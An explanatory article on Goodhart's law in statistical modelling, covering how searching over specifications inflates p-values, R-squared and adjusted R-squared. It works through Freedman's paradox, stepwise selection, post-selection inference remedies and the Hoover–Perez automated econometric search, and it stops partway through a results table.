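# Goodhart's law in automated scientific model building: when p-values, R-squared and variance inflation factors become targets

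## Regression diagnostics, and what Goodhart and Campbell said about targets

Scientists usually judge a statistical model by a few diagnostics, which are statistics computed from the fitted model and its data that readers take as signs of the model's quality. Many diagnostics have an acceptance threshold, a fixed value that the diagnostic must meet before a researcher keeps the model, reports it or gets it into a journal. The best known is a p-value below 0.05. Thresholds work tolerably well when a researcher plans one model and fits it, but much less well when a person or a program keeps adjusting the model until the numbers pass. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and regression illustrates it well.

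### A regression on six plots

Linear regression expresses an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, called predictors, plus an error. In an invented example, a farmer spreads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 bags of fertiliser on six plots and harvests 2, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 7 tonnes of potatoes. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the line that minimises the sum of squared differences between the actual and predicted yields. For these plots, the line is yield = 1 + 0.86 × bags. The weight 0.86 is the coefficient of fertiliser, which means each additional bag is associated with 0.86 more tonnes of potatoes.

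Six plots could show a slope like that by luck, and the p-value measures how easily. *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* quotes the American Statistical Association's definition of the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. The fertiliser coefficient has a p-value of 0.016. If fertiliser had no relation to yield, and the errors were independent draws from one normal distribution, about 1.6% of such six-plot trials would show a slope at least this far from zero.

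Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the association's 2016 principles, which include warnings that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and should not settle a scientific conclusion merely because it passes a threshold. Judging the size of an effect requires the coefficient and its uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the fertiliser slope runs from 0.27 to 1.45 tonnes per bag, so the data are consistent with both a weak fertiliser and an excellent one.

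R-squared (R²) measures fit as the share of the outcome's variation around its mean that the model accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the squared misses to the total squared variation, which on the six plots is 1 − 3.14/16, or about 0.80. R² describes the data already in hand, and it never falls when an analyst adds a predictor, even an irrelevant one. If the farmer rolls a die once per plot, gets 5, 2, 6, 1, 3 and 4, and enters the rolls as a second predictor, R² rises to 0.82.

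Adjusted R² penalizes each added predictor. With n observations and m predictors it equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − m − 1), and adding the die rolls correctly lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70. But the penalty offsets only the average gain from a worthless predictor. Had the die come up 2, 5, 1, 6, 3, 4, adjusted R² would have risen to 0.78. In a sample this small, a worthless predictor raises it about 39% of the time, so a farmer who keeps rolling will soon get a set of rolls that does. The formula counts only the predictors in the final model, not those the analyst tried and discarded.

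The variance inflation factor (VIF) concerns overlap among predictors. For predictor j it is

VIF = 1/(1 − R²ⱼ),

where R²ⱼ is the R² from a regression of predictor j on all the other predictors. If the others can reproduce 90% of its variation, the VIF is 10, a common ceiling, and the variance of its coefficient is ten times what it would be without the overlap, other things equal. Say the farmer also gave the plots 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5 barrels of water. Water and fertiliser match exactly on the first four plots, so only the last two carry any information about which of them did the work. The VIF is 9.0. With both predictors in the model the fertiliser coefficient jumps to 1.90 and water gets −1.10, as if watering harmed potatoes.

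| Predictors in the model | Fertiliser coefficient | Its p-value | R² | Adjusted R² | Fertiliser's VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | 0.86 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Fertiliser, die rolls | 0.83 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Fertiliser, water | 1.90 | 0.014 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 9.0 |

All three models meet the thresholds of p < 0.05 and VIF < 10, but their estimates of the effect of a bag of fertiliser differ by a factor of more than two. The model with water fits best, but its credibility depends on two plots. If water affects yield, the model without it has omitted-variable bias, which is the error in a coefficient when the analyst leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included one. The VIF cannot show whether water belongs in the model, because its calculation doesn't use the outcome.

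Each row of the table is one specification, a full set of choices about the sample, outcome, variables, functional form and estimator. A specification search means trying several specifications on the same data and keeping one because of its results.

### Four kinds of validity

What a scientist wants from the potato data is a claim that holds up, for instance that fertiliser raises yields. Validity here means whether the evidence supports such a claim, as distinct from whether the model's diagnostics look good. The distinction has a long pedigree in the work of the American psychologist Donald Campbell and his collaborators. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments, treat validity as the approximate truth of an inference. On their account it belongs to inferences and never to methods, so that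 even a randomised experiment does not guarantee it. They divide it into four kinds:

- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the presumed cause and effect vary together, and how strongly. On the farm: do plots with more fertiliser yield more?
- Internal validity concerns whether that covariation is causal. The farmer may have spread the most fertiliser on the plots with the best soil.
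- Construct validity concerns whether the things measured stand for the general ideas in the claim. Tonnes of potatoes may be a poor measure of productivity if half of them are rotten.
- External validity concerns whether the relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measurements, such as another farm in a dry year.

All four diagnostics concern statistical conclusion validity. The p-value bears on whether there is covariation, R² and adjusted R² on its strength, and the VIF on how precisely the data can apportion it among predictors. None of these numbers would change if the farmer had favoured the good soil, if the potatoes were rotten, or if the result held nowhere else. A model can therefore pass every threshold in the table and leave the other three questions unanswered, even without any searching. Searching also weakens the one answer that the diagnostics could give.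 Shadish and colleagues list "fishing", their name for repeated tests without a correction for their number, among nine threats to statistical conclusion validity.

### Three statements about targets

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks, hoping to control inflation, began to set targets for monetary aggregates, which are measures of the amount of money in an economy. Each country picked the aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalled that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart's 1975 conference paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience as "troublesome and at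 times unhappy". At that conference, in Sydney, Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that any statistical regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis, and was surprised when people began to use it seriously.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) reached a similar idea from the evaluation of social programmes, in what Campbell called pessimistic laws. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence was, by his own description, mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are good. Some police departments,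 under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, delayed recording complaints until they had solved them. They also rewarded burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, including, one researcher believed, some they had not committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but that they lost that value when the score became the goal.

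Most people now know the law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities, not from Goodhart or Campbell. Keith Hoskin had published a very similar version the year before.

The three claims differ in scope and mechanism. Goodhart's concerns a correlation that an authority tries to use for control. Campbell's is that the more a number is used, the more it is corrupted, and this requires people with a stake in the number. Strathern's is the most absolute, covering any measure and any target, and it names no mechanism. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a number under pressure can lose only some of its meaning. For statistical models, we usually need to know how much meaning is lost, and that requires a more exact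 account of how the loss happens.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suppose a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and who accepts whatever has M at or above some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. They distinguish four variants, which they note do not exactly match what Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed.

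The regressional variant needs nothing except imperfect measurement. Let

M = G + noise,

with the noise normally distributed. Whoever selects for high M selects for high G and for lucky noise at once. Some numbers make this concrete. Let G and the noise be independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accept only candidates with M of at least 2. About 8% pass. Their average M is 2.64 and their average G is 1.32, so half of the apparent excellence is luck. Harder selection widens the gap:

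| Candidates tried | Average M of the best | Average G of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The values in the right-hand column rise, so under this variant, picking by the proxy still finds better candidates than picking at random. The mistake is to take the score at face value. The benefit of picking by the proxy depends on how much G varies among the candidates. If G is zero for all of them, as when a researcher tests a thousand useless predictors, the best will still score 3.24 on average, entirely because of noise.

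The extremal variant appears when selecting for extreme values of a metric leads to a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an anemometer in winds beyond its design limit. R² can fail in the same way. When models have few predictors and many observations, a higher R² often does mean a better description of the world. But with six field plots and five predictors, least squares can normally fit every point exactly, giving an R² of 1 even if the predictors are random numbers.

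In the causal variant, the regulator acts on the system and so breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a classroom example: pupils near the front tend to get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest pupils forward, the relationship will probably vanish. The most direct form is to set M itself, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. Similarly, deleting water from the potato regression cuts fertiliser's VIF from 9 to 1, but the farmer knows no more than before about which of the two made the potatoes grow.

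In the adversarial variant, a second party has its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the closest to Campbell's law. In science, the regulator might be a journal that wants true findings and screens for p < 0.05, and the second party an author who wants a publication. The screen is hard to remove once everyone has learned it. Wasserstein and Lazar open *The ASA Statement on p-Values* with the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because they were taught it in college.

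The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. For example, an author under adversarial pressure may simply run many honest regressions and report the best one, in which case the damage is regressional.

### How searching inflates significance

For p-values one can work out the size of that damage. Consider null data, which someone has built so that the effect under test is exactly zero and every significant result is false. The false positive rate of a procedure is the share of true null hypotheses that it rejects, and a single test at level α = 0.05 has a rate of 5% by design. It therefore stays quiet with probability 0.95. Two independent tests both stay quiet with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k of them with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. The chance of at least one false positive is what remains:

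1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

When no real effects exist, the chance of at least one false positive among independent tests at the 0.05 level is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and 99.4% for a hundred. The smallest p-value looks the same as it would if its test had been the only one. Among twenty such tests, it is 0.03 or lower 46% of the time, so a reader who sees "p = 0.03" needs to know about the other nineteen. The Bonferroni correction for k tests is to test each hypothesis at α/k, which is 0.0025 for twenty tests at α = 0.05. No one can apply it without knowing the number of tests, so the American Statistical Association's principles also demand full reporting.

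Specifications tried on one data set are rarely independent. They share most of their observations and variables, so their results tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the inflation of the false-positive rate. With two tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.05 + 0.05 minus the chance that both give one. Independent tests both give one with probability 0.0025, so the total is 9.75%. The total falls to 5% if the tests always agree. Twenty related regressions therefore give a rate between 5% and 64%, depending on how closely related they are.

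But twenty tests at 0.05 produce one false positive on average, regardless of how correlated they are. If fewer data sets contain false positives, those that do must contain more of them on average. An analyst who finds that seven of twenty similar regressions are significant may mistake the agreement for robustness when one chance pattern in the sample produced all seven.

### Data that the search has not touched

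Under the model M = G + noise, measuring the winner again with fresh noise corrects for the noise that helped select it. The best of 100 candidates in the table above had an average M of 3.55. Measured again, it would score 1.77 on average, which is its true G. In model building, the second measurement comes from held-out data, which the analyst keeps out of fitting and selection and uses only to test the finished model.

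The six plots illustrate the difference. The line fitted to all six misses the last plot's yield by 0.86 tonnes. A line fitted to only the first five plots predicts 5.2 tonnes for the sixth, which yielded 7, a miss of 1.8. The smaller error made the model look better than it was because the sixth plot had been used to fit the line. Cross-validation repeats this test across the whole data set, fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest until every observation has been held out. This wastes less data than permanently setting a portion aside.

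Both methods protect against regressional failure as long as the second measurement stays out of the search. An analyst who tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the best cross-validated score has turned that score into a new M, and is now selecting partly on its noise. Held-out data from the same farm also share the farm's peculiarities. If the plots with the best soil got the most fertiliser, a model will predict the held-out plots very well and be just as wrong about what fertiliser does. Predicting those plots well is further evidence for statistical conclusion validity, but evidence about external validity requires observations from somewhere else.

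### Pressure without intent

Selection pressure has the same statistical effect whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Campbell's contractors knew what they were doing, but a doctoral student who drops an odd observation, adds a control variable and stops when the result "makes sense" applies this pressure in good faith. Stepwise regression, an old and widely available procedure, applies it automatically by adding and removing predictors according to their p-values or a similar criterion. A coding agent, meaning a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and revises its work without step-by-step direction, also applies it if instructed to find a significant effect.

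Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimising power is directed at the proxy, and the three searchers do differ in that power. A person may try a few dozen specifications in an afternoon, while a computer can fit all 1,048,576 subsets of twenty candidate predictors.

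## Freedman's experiment: significant regressions from random numbers

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*, a short paper about a common practice. An analyst fits a regression with many predictors, drops the ones that look useless, refits with the rest and reports the second regression. Freedman tested this on random numbers. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so no column was related to any other. He treated the last column as the outcome and the other fifty as predictors.

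### Two passes over noise

The first pass regressed the outcome on all fifty predictors. The second kept only the predictors with p-values below 0.25, a loose screen, and refitted the regression on the same 100 rows. Besides the p-value of each coefficient, Freedman looked at the F-test, which tests whether all the coefficients are zero at once. With n observations and k predictors, its statistic is

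F = (R²/k) / ((1 − R²)/(n − k − 1)).

It averages close to 1 when the predictors are worthless, and a value well above 1 gives a small p-value.

Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, repeated Freedman's experiment with a new table of random numbers and got similar results. The adjusted R² values below are calculated from Raftery's figures.

| | First pass | Second pass |
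|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 50 | 21 |
| R² | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| Coefficients with p < 0.05 | 7 | 14 |

A careful reader would probably discount the first regression, but the second looks like a discovery. Raftery also ran the usual checks for outliers, curvature, unequal variance and correlated errors, and found no problems, because the errors really were independent and normal. Variance inflation factors would not have helped either, since in a table like this they average about 2 in the first pass and less in the second, far below the ceiling of 10.

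Raftery's table had more low p-values than chance produces on average. Of its fifty noise predictors, 21 passed the screen at 0.25 and 7 had p-values below 0.05, compared with expected counts of 12.5 and 2.5. *Freedman's paradox*, a blog post by Alexej (2017), reports averages over 1,000 such tables, where Freedman had used ten. Between the first and second pass, the average R² fell from 0.50 to 0.31, the average F rose from 1.05 to 3.28, and the average p-value of the F-test dropped from 0.50 to 0.011. The typical second pass is therefore less extreme than Raftery's, but its p-value is still well below 0.05.

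### Why noise has an R² of one half

The first-pass R² has nothing to do with screening. A hundred observations can vary around their mean in 99 independent directions. If the outcome is pure noise, each direction carries 1/99 of its variation on average. A regression on fifty predictors accounts for fifty of those directions, whatever the predictors are, so the expected R² is

k/(n − 1) = 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

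Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the full distribution of R-squared, which is beta with parameters k/2 and (n − k − 1)/2. Its standard deviation here is 0.07, so Raftery's 0.60 is high but not unusual.

More data help only if the number of predictors doesn't grow in proportion. Freedman showed that when n and k both increase while k/n approaches a fixed ratio ρ, R² converges to ρ, F converges to 1, and the share of coefficients significant at level α converges to α. A regression of noise on 500 predictors with 1,000 observations has an R² near 0.5, while one on 50 predictors with 10,000 observations has an R² near 0.005. The F-test accounts for both k and n, so in the first pass its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it should be.

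The screen invalidates the F-test. Suppose for simplicity that the fifty predictors are exactly uncorrelated, so that R² is a sum of fifty contributions. Each contribution is proportional to z², where z is a standard normal draw, and z² averages 1. Passing the screen at 0.25 requires |z| above 1.15, and draws that far from zero have an average z² of 2.89. The quarter of the predictors that pass therefore account for 0.25 × 2.89, or 72%, of the original R², so R² falls only to about 0.37.

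Discarding predictors also inflates F. In the second pass, the discarded predictors become part of the error term, where noise should contribute an average of 1 per predictor. But their average z² is only 0.37, so the estimated error variance falls to about 0.73 of its true value. F is the average z² of the kept predictors, 2.89, divided by 0.73, or about 4. The standard F-test compares this with the distribution for a dozen predictors picked in advance, where values near 4 are very rare.

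The second-pass R² in Ding's simulation of 1,000 tables centres around 0.37, while Alexej's average was 0.31. Random columns are never exactly uncorrelated, so a predictor that looked strong after adjustment for 49 others can look weaker after adjustment for eleven. That would explain Alexej's lower figure, but it should have lowered Ding's too, and it is unclear why it did not. Both values are far above the R² of 0.12 expected from a dozen noise predictors chosen in advance.

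### Adjusted R² after the screen

Adjusted R² works in the first pass, where an R² equal to the expected value of 50/99 gives an adjusted value of exactly zero. It fails in the second pass. In Raftery's run, it rose from 0.19 to 0.37 while plain R² decreased, so an analyst who relied on it would have preferred the screened model. With Alexej's averages, it rises from zero to about 0.21.

As with the farmer's die rolls, the formula ignores what was discarded, here 29 predictors. If the adjustment counts all fifty predictors, Raftery's second-pass R² of 0.50 becomes an adjusted R² of −0.01. This correction is too harsh, since the 21 retained predictors cannot fit better than the full fifty, but it shows how much of the apparent fit came from selecting among the candidates.

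Choosing predictors by adjusted R² is worse. Ding's textbook proves that adding predictors raises adjusted R² exactly when the F statistic for the addition exceeds 1. For a single predictor, in all but small samples, that means a p-value below about 0.32, a looser screen than Freedman's. Breiman and Spector (1992) compared methods for choosing among submodels and found that adjusted R² and Mallows's Cp, another measure of fit that penalizes model size, were highly biased. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, which resamples the data, did best.

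### Stepwise selection

Freedman screened once. Stepwise regression screens repeatedly, and it comes in several versions.

- Forward selection starts with no predictors. It tries each candidate alone, adds the one with the smallest p-value, then tries each remaining candidate alongside the one already in the model, and continues until no candidate passes the entry threshold.
- Backward elimination starts with every candidate, removes the one with the largest p-value, refits, and continues until all the remaining predictors pass. It needs more observations than coefficients. Econometricians' general-to-specific search begins the same way but adds further tests along the path.
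- Mixed versions add predictors as in forward selection, and after each addition remove any predictor that no longer passes.

Many programs replace the p-value with Akaike's information criterion (AIC). For a model with k predictors and an intercept,

AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2(k + 1),

where RSS is the sum of squared misses and a lower AIC is better. This looks like a different principle, but in a stepwise search it is mostly a different threshold. All the candidates at a given step carry the same penalty of 2, so the one that lowers AIC most is also the one with the smallest p-value. The criterion only determines when to stop. With 100 observations, the first forward step accepts a predictor if its p-value is below about 0.16. When backward elimination starts from Freedman's fifty predictors, so few observations are left over for estimating the error that a predictor can stay with a p-value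 of up to about 0.32.

Forward selection on Freedman's data starts by picking the strongest of fifty chance correlations. The probability that at least one of them has p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and some noise variable is almost certain to meet the AIC threshold. On Raftery's table, stepwise selection produced a model with four predictors and an R² of 0.18. All four coefficients were significant at 0.05, and two at 0.01. Many readers would find this model more persuasive than the one with 21 predictors because it looks more restrained.

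### What happens to the retained coefficients

Researchers usually have at least a few real predictors among their candidates, so an all-noise table is an extreme case. Flack and Chang (1987) simulated the more usual situation in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*. In most samples a large percentage of the selected variables was still noise, particularly when there were many candidates relative to observations, and adjusted R² was highly inflated.

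Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured how often confidence intervals include the true coefficients after stepwise selection. They generated 10,000 data sets, each with 40 observations and 20 noise predictors, and ran stepwise selection with a threshold of 0.15 for entry and removal, the default in SAS. Every true coefficient was zero, so a 95% confidence interval should have included zero 95% of the time. For the coefficients that stepwise selection retained, the intervals included zero 41.9% of the time. Lukacs and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be 0%, because a coefficient with p < 0.05 has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

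They also gave one predictor a weak real effect, a coefficient of 0.05, and added seven noise predictors. When stepwise selection kept the real predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. A rough calculation shows why. With 40 observations the standard error is about 0.16, so an estimate must lie beyond about ±0.23 to be significant at the 0.15 level, which rules out any estimate near 0.05. Nearly a quarter of the retained estimates have the wrong sign. These pull the average down to 0.168, so the typical retained estimate is even further from the true value than the average suggests.

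Lukacs and colleagues argue that the problem arises whenever an analyst picks a single best model from a small sample and draws conclusions from that model alone, whether or not the selection is stepwise. AIC-based selection gave similar results. They instead average each coefficient over all 1,048,576 possible models, weighting the models by a small-sample version of AIC and counting the coefficient as zero in models that omit its predictor. The resulting intervals included the true value about 96% of the time. The estimate of the weak effect averaged 0.031, still below the true value but much closer to it.

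The damage depends heavily on how many observations there are per candidate variable. In *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, L. S. Freedman (not David), Pee and Midthune (1992) put the point of practical concern at about one candidate for every four observations. David Freedman's table had one for every two. In a simulation on the statistics blog freerangestats.info (2024), with 1,000 observations and 100 noise predictors, stepwise selection raised the share of false positives only from 6% to 8%. This is reassuring about the procedure but less so about the published table, because the 8% is a share of all 100 candidates. A reader who sees only the selected variables will see a much higher proportion of significant coefficients, all of them false positives.

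### Splitting the sample

The oldest remedy is to screen predictors on one part of the data and test them on the rest, which is held out. An ordinary test on the held-out data has its nominal false positive rate no matter how the analyst searched the first part. If a dozen noise predictors pass the screen, each has only a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05 in the held-out data.

Splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect, because halving the sample makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large. If a planned test on the full sample would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test on half the sample would detect it 51% of the time. The predictor also has to pass the screen on the other half, which happens 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.25, so the overall chance of detection is about 40%. An even split isn't possible in Freedman's own example, because with 50 rows and 51 coefficients,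 counting the intercept, the first pass would fit perfectly and leave nothing for estimating the error.

Splitting the data also doesn't correct for a real predictor that the screen missed. *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference* (2016) describes the resulting bias in the reduced model, which is the same omitted-variable bias as in the potato regression without water. One option is to interpret each coefficient more narrowly, as the association after adjusting for only the other selected predictors. The data must also be split only once, because picking the best of several random splits is itself a search.

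### Intervals that cover every submodel

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, use all the data and widen the confidence intervals instead. An ordinary 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 2 standard errors. Theirs is the estimate plus or minus K standard errors. They choose K large enough that, with probability at least 95%, the intervals for all coefficients in all possible submodels contain their targets at once. Because this covers every submodel the analyst could select, the guarantee holds whether the analyst uses stepwise selection, looks at plots, or deliberately hunts for the largest coefficient.

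In this approach a predictor has a different coefficient in each submodel, because "the effect of fertiliser" and "the effect of fertiliser at a given amount of water" are different quantities. The coefficients don't have to be causal effects, and no submodel has to be true, but the errors must be normal with constant variance, and the analyst needs a valid independent estimate of that variance. With p candidate predictors there can be p × 2ᵖ⁻¹ coefficients to cover, or about 10 million for twenty candidates. Computers find K by simulation, which Berk and colleagues considered accurate for up to about twenty candidates. For more than that, there are cruder upper bounds.

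K grows with the number of candidates, p, at a rate between √(log p) and √p depending on how the predictors are correlated. For fifty candidates and a known error variance, K is 3.3 if the candidates are uncorrelated and never exceeds 8.2, the value from Scheffé's older and more general method. Even in the best case, the intervals are about 1.7 times the ordinary width, and an effect that a planned test would detect 80% of the time is detected only 31% of the time. Narrower intervals would not give the same guarantee, because, as *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows, inference that is valid after any selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference over all the submodels.

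### Conditioning on the selection

An analyst who knows the selection rule can calculate how it distorted the p-values. The simplest case comes from *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025), which covers researchers who look at individual coefficients only after the overall F-test rejects. If there is only one predictor and it has no effect, the F-test and the test of its coefficient are the same test, so the coefficient is significant in every analysis that passes the screen, and the false positive rate among those analyses is 100%.

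Conditional selective inference corrects this by comparing the result only with other data sets that would have passed the same selection. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value reported only if it is below 0.05 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Dividing it by 0.05 restores its usual meaning, so a reported 0.03 becomes 0.6. For Freedman's screen with uncorrelated predictors and a known error variance, the divisor is 0.25, so a predictor that passes the screen needs an ordinary p-value below 0.0125 to count as significant at 0.05. The same idea applies to stepwise selection, but the calculation is more complicated because each step depends on the ones before it. In a simulation of forward selection with 100 observations and 40 predictors, *Selective Sequential Model Selection* (2015) found that the ordinary p-values were much too small, while the adjusted ones had the correct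 distribution.

Here is how the approaches compare on the same effect, assuming a large sample, a known error variance and uncorrelated predictors:

| Procedure | What the analyst must know | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test | The model, before seeing the data | 80% |
| Conditioning on a screen at 0.25 | The exact selection rule | 62% |
| Screening on half, testing on half | That the search never touched the second half | 40% |
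| Covering all submodels of 50 predictors | The full list of candidates | 31% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the last row, because its guarantee covers all the reported coefficients jointly, while the others control the error for each coefficient separately. Still, knowing the rule clearly helps a lot. The conditional method is powerful, but it gives almost no information about predictors near the cutoff. For example, a predictor that passed the screen with p = 0.24 gets an adjusted value of 0.96.

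The method also depends on how accurately the analyst can describe the rule. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.08 if the screening threshold was 0.25 and 0.20 if it was 0.10, so an analyst who can't say which threshold was used can't tell which correction is right. Berk and colleagues say the analyst would have to specify the rule in advance for every eventuality, follow it strictly, and not improve on it afterwards. They doubt that this is realistic outside well-conducted clinical trials. If a program did the search, the analyst can at least rerun it on null data and count the false positives. That isn't possible when a person decides in retrospect that only one of two similar variables belongs in the model, because no one can write that decision down as a rule.

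Berk and colleagues designed their wider intervals for that person, but the intervals cover only models built from subsets of a fixed list of predictors, for one outcome and one sample. If the analyst also drops some outliers, takes the logarithm of the outcome or swaps it for another measure, the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

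## Automated model selection in econometrics: Hoover and Perez, and Autometrics

Anyone can test a search that follows a written rule by running it on artificial data and counting its mistakes. In the early 1980s the economist Michael Lovell tested three simple ways of choosing economic models and found that they performed poorly. In 1999 Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez tested a search that uses diagnostics at every step and found that it often recovered exactly the right model. Their work and the studies that built on it are the best evidence that a search guided by diagnostics can succeed.

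### The charge of data mining

Economists can seldom run experiments, and theory rarely settles which variables belong in an equation or how long a change takes to have its effect, so they try many versions. A VoxEU column on data mining traces criticism of this practice back to 1940, when Milton Friedman criticised Jan Tinbergen for choosing equations "because they yield high coefficients of correlation". Edward Leamer wrote a book about it, *Specification Searches* (1978), and in a 1983 article described economists who fit perhaps thousands of models and report the ones they find pleasing. As a remedy, he proposed extreme-bounds analysis, which fits the regression with many combinations of control variables and reports the full range of estimates for the coefficient of interest.

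Lovell's 1983 paper offered a discount instead. If an analyst searches c candidate predictors and reports the best k, a coefficient that looks significant at level α should count as significant only at level

1 − (1 − α)ʳ, where r = c/k.

Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, reproduces Lovell's figures for searches that report two variables at the 5% level. The true significance level is 12% with five candidates, 40% with twenty and 92% with a hundred. The 40% is lower than the 64% chance of at least one false positive in twenty independent tests because Lovell's rule in effect treats each of the two reported variables as the best of ten. Under this rule, an analyst who reports two of twenty candidates needs a p-value of about 0.005 to claim significance at 5%.

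Lovell also tried a more realistic experiment with twenty actual macroeconomic series. He built artificial outcomes from a few of the series plus random errors, so that he knew which variables belonged, and let three procedures search all twenty. One was stepwise regression. Another picked the set of variables with the highest adjusted R². The third used t-statistics, which are coefficients divided by their standard errors, and picked the set whose smallest t-statistic was as large as possible. Hoover gives the average error rates for four of Lovell's models, with all tests at a nominal 5%:

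| Search procedure | Variables falsely selected | True variables missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise regression | 30% | 15% |
| Highest adjusted R² | 53% | 8% |
| Largest minimum t-statistic | 81% | 0% |

Even the most careful of the three search methods selected false variables at six times its stated rate. The VoxEU column agrees with Lovell that choosing variables by best fit works badly, but argues that this is not a reason to reject every search method.

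### The cost of not searching

One response to Lovell would be to write down a single model and test it once. Hoover objects that this model may be wrong, and illustrates the problem with an example from the statistician Søren Johansen. A computer generates 100 observations, each equal to 0.9 times the previous one, plus 1, plus a random error. The long-run mean of such a series is 10.

An analyst who treats the observations as independent estimates the mean at 9.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.69 to 9.59, and so rejects the true value. An analyst who adds the previous observation as a predictor gets almost the same estimate, 9.12, but an interval from 6.88 to 11.37, which includes the true value. The first result is wrong even though nobody searched for it. The problem is visible in the first model's residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values, which stay high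 or low for long stretches when they should be unrelated to one another. A standard test would most likely detect this pattern.

This kind of testing is central to the London School of Economics (LSE) approach, which David Hendry led. Its practitioners begin with a model general enough to pass the tests and then simplify it, a method called general-to-specific modelling. Unlike stepwise backward elimination, this method also tests the residuals and the stability of the coefficients.

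### How the algorithm works

For years, general-to-specific modelling depended on the modeller's skill. Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, turned part of this practice into an algorithm and tested it on 1,000 replications of each of nine models patterned after Lovell's. Becker, Paruolo and Saltelli later reran the experiment and described it in detail in *Exploring Hoover and Perez’s experimental designs using global sensitivity analysis*. The 40 candidate variables were 18 US macroeconomic series, the previous quarter's value of each, and four past values of the outcome. They allowed about 1.1 trillion possible models, with only 139 quarters of data.

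The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit the general model with all forty candidates and rank them by t-statistic.
2. Start ten separate paths, each by deleting a different one of the ten weakest predictors. With a single path, an unlucky early deletion could remove a variable that matters and leave others standing in for it.
3. On each path, keep deleting the weakest remaining predictor. After every deletion, run six tests at the chosen significance level. They check whether the residuals are normal, whether they are unrelated to their own past, whether their variance depends on recent shocks, whether the coefficients are stable across two parts of the sample, whether they still hold in the last tenth of it, and whether the smaller model fits significantly worse than the general one.
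4. If any test rejects, restore the predictor and try another. When no deletion passes, try removing all the remaining insignificant predictors at once on the full sample, and keep the smaller model if it passes.
5. Among the models at the ends of the ten paths, choose the one with the smallest estimated error variance.

For a given outcome variable, the model with the smallest error variance also has the highest adjusted R². The last step therefore uses a criterion that did badly in Lovell's experiment, but only to choose among the models that remain after the earlier steps, of which there are at most ten.

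### How often it found the true model

Becker and colleagues report how often the algorithm selected exactly the right predictors, with none missing and none added. These are some of their results:

| Predictors in the true model | Tests at 1% | Tests at 5% | Tests at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pure noise) | 79% | 30% | 7% |
| The outcome's previous value | 77% | 27% | 7% |
| Money supply | 82% | 31% | 7% |
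| Money supply, government purchases | 71% | 28% | 8% |
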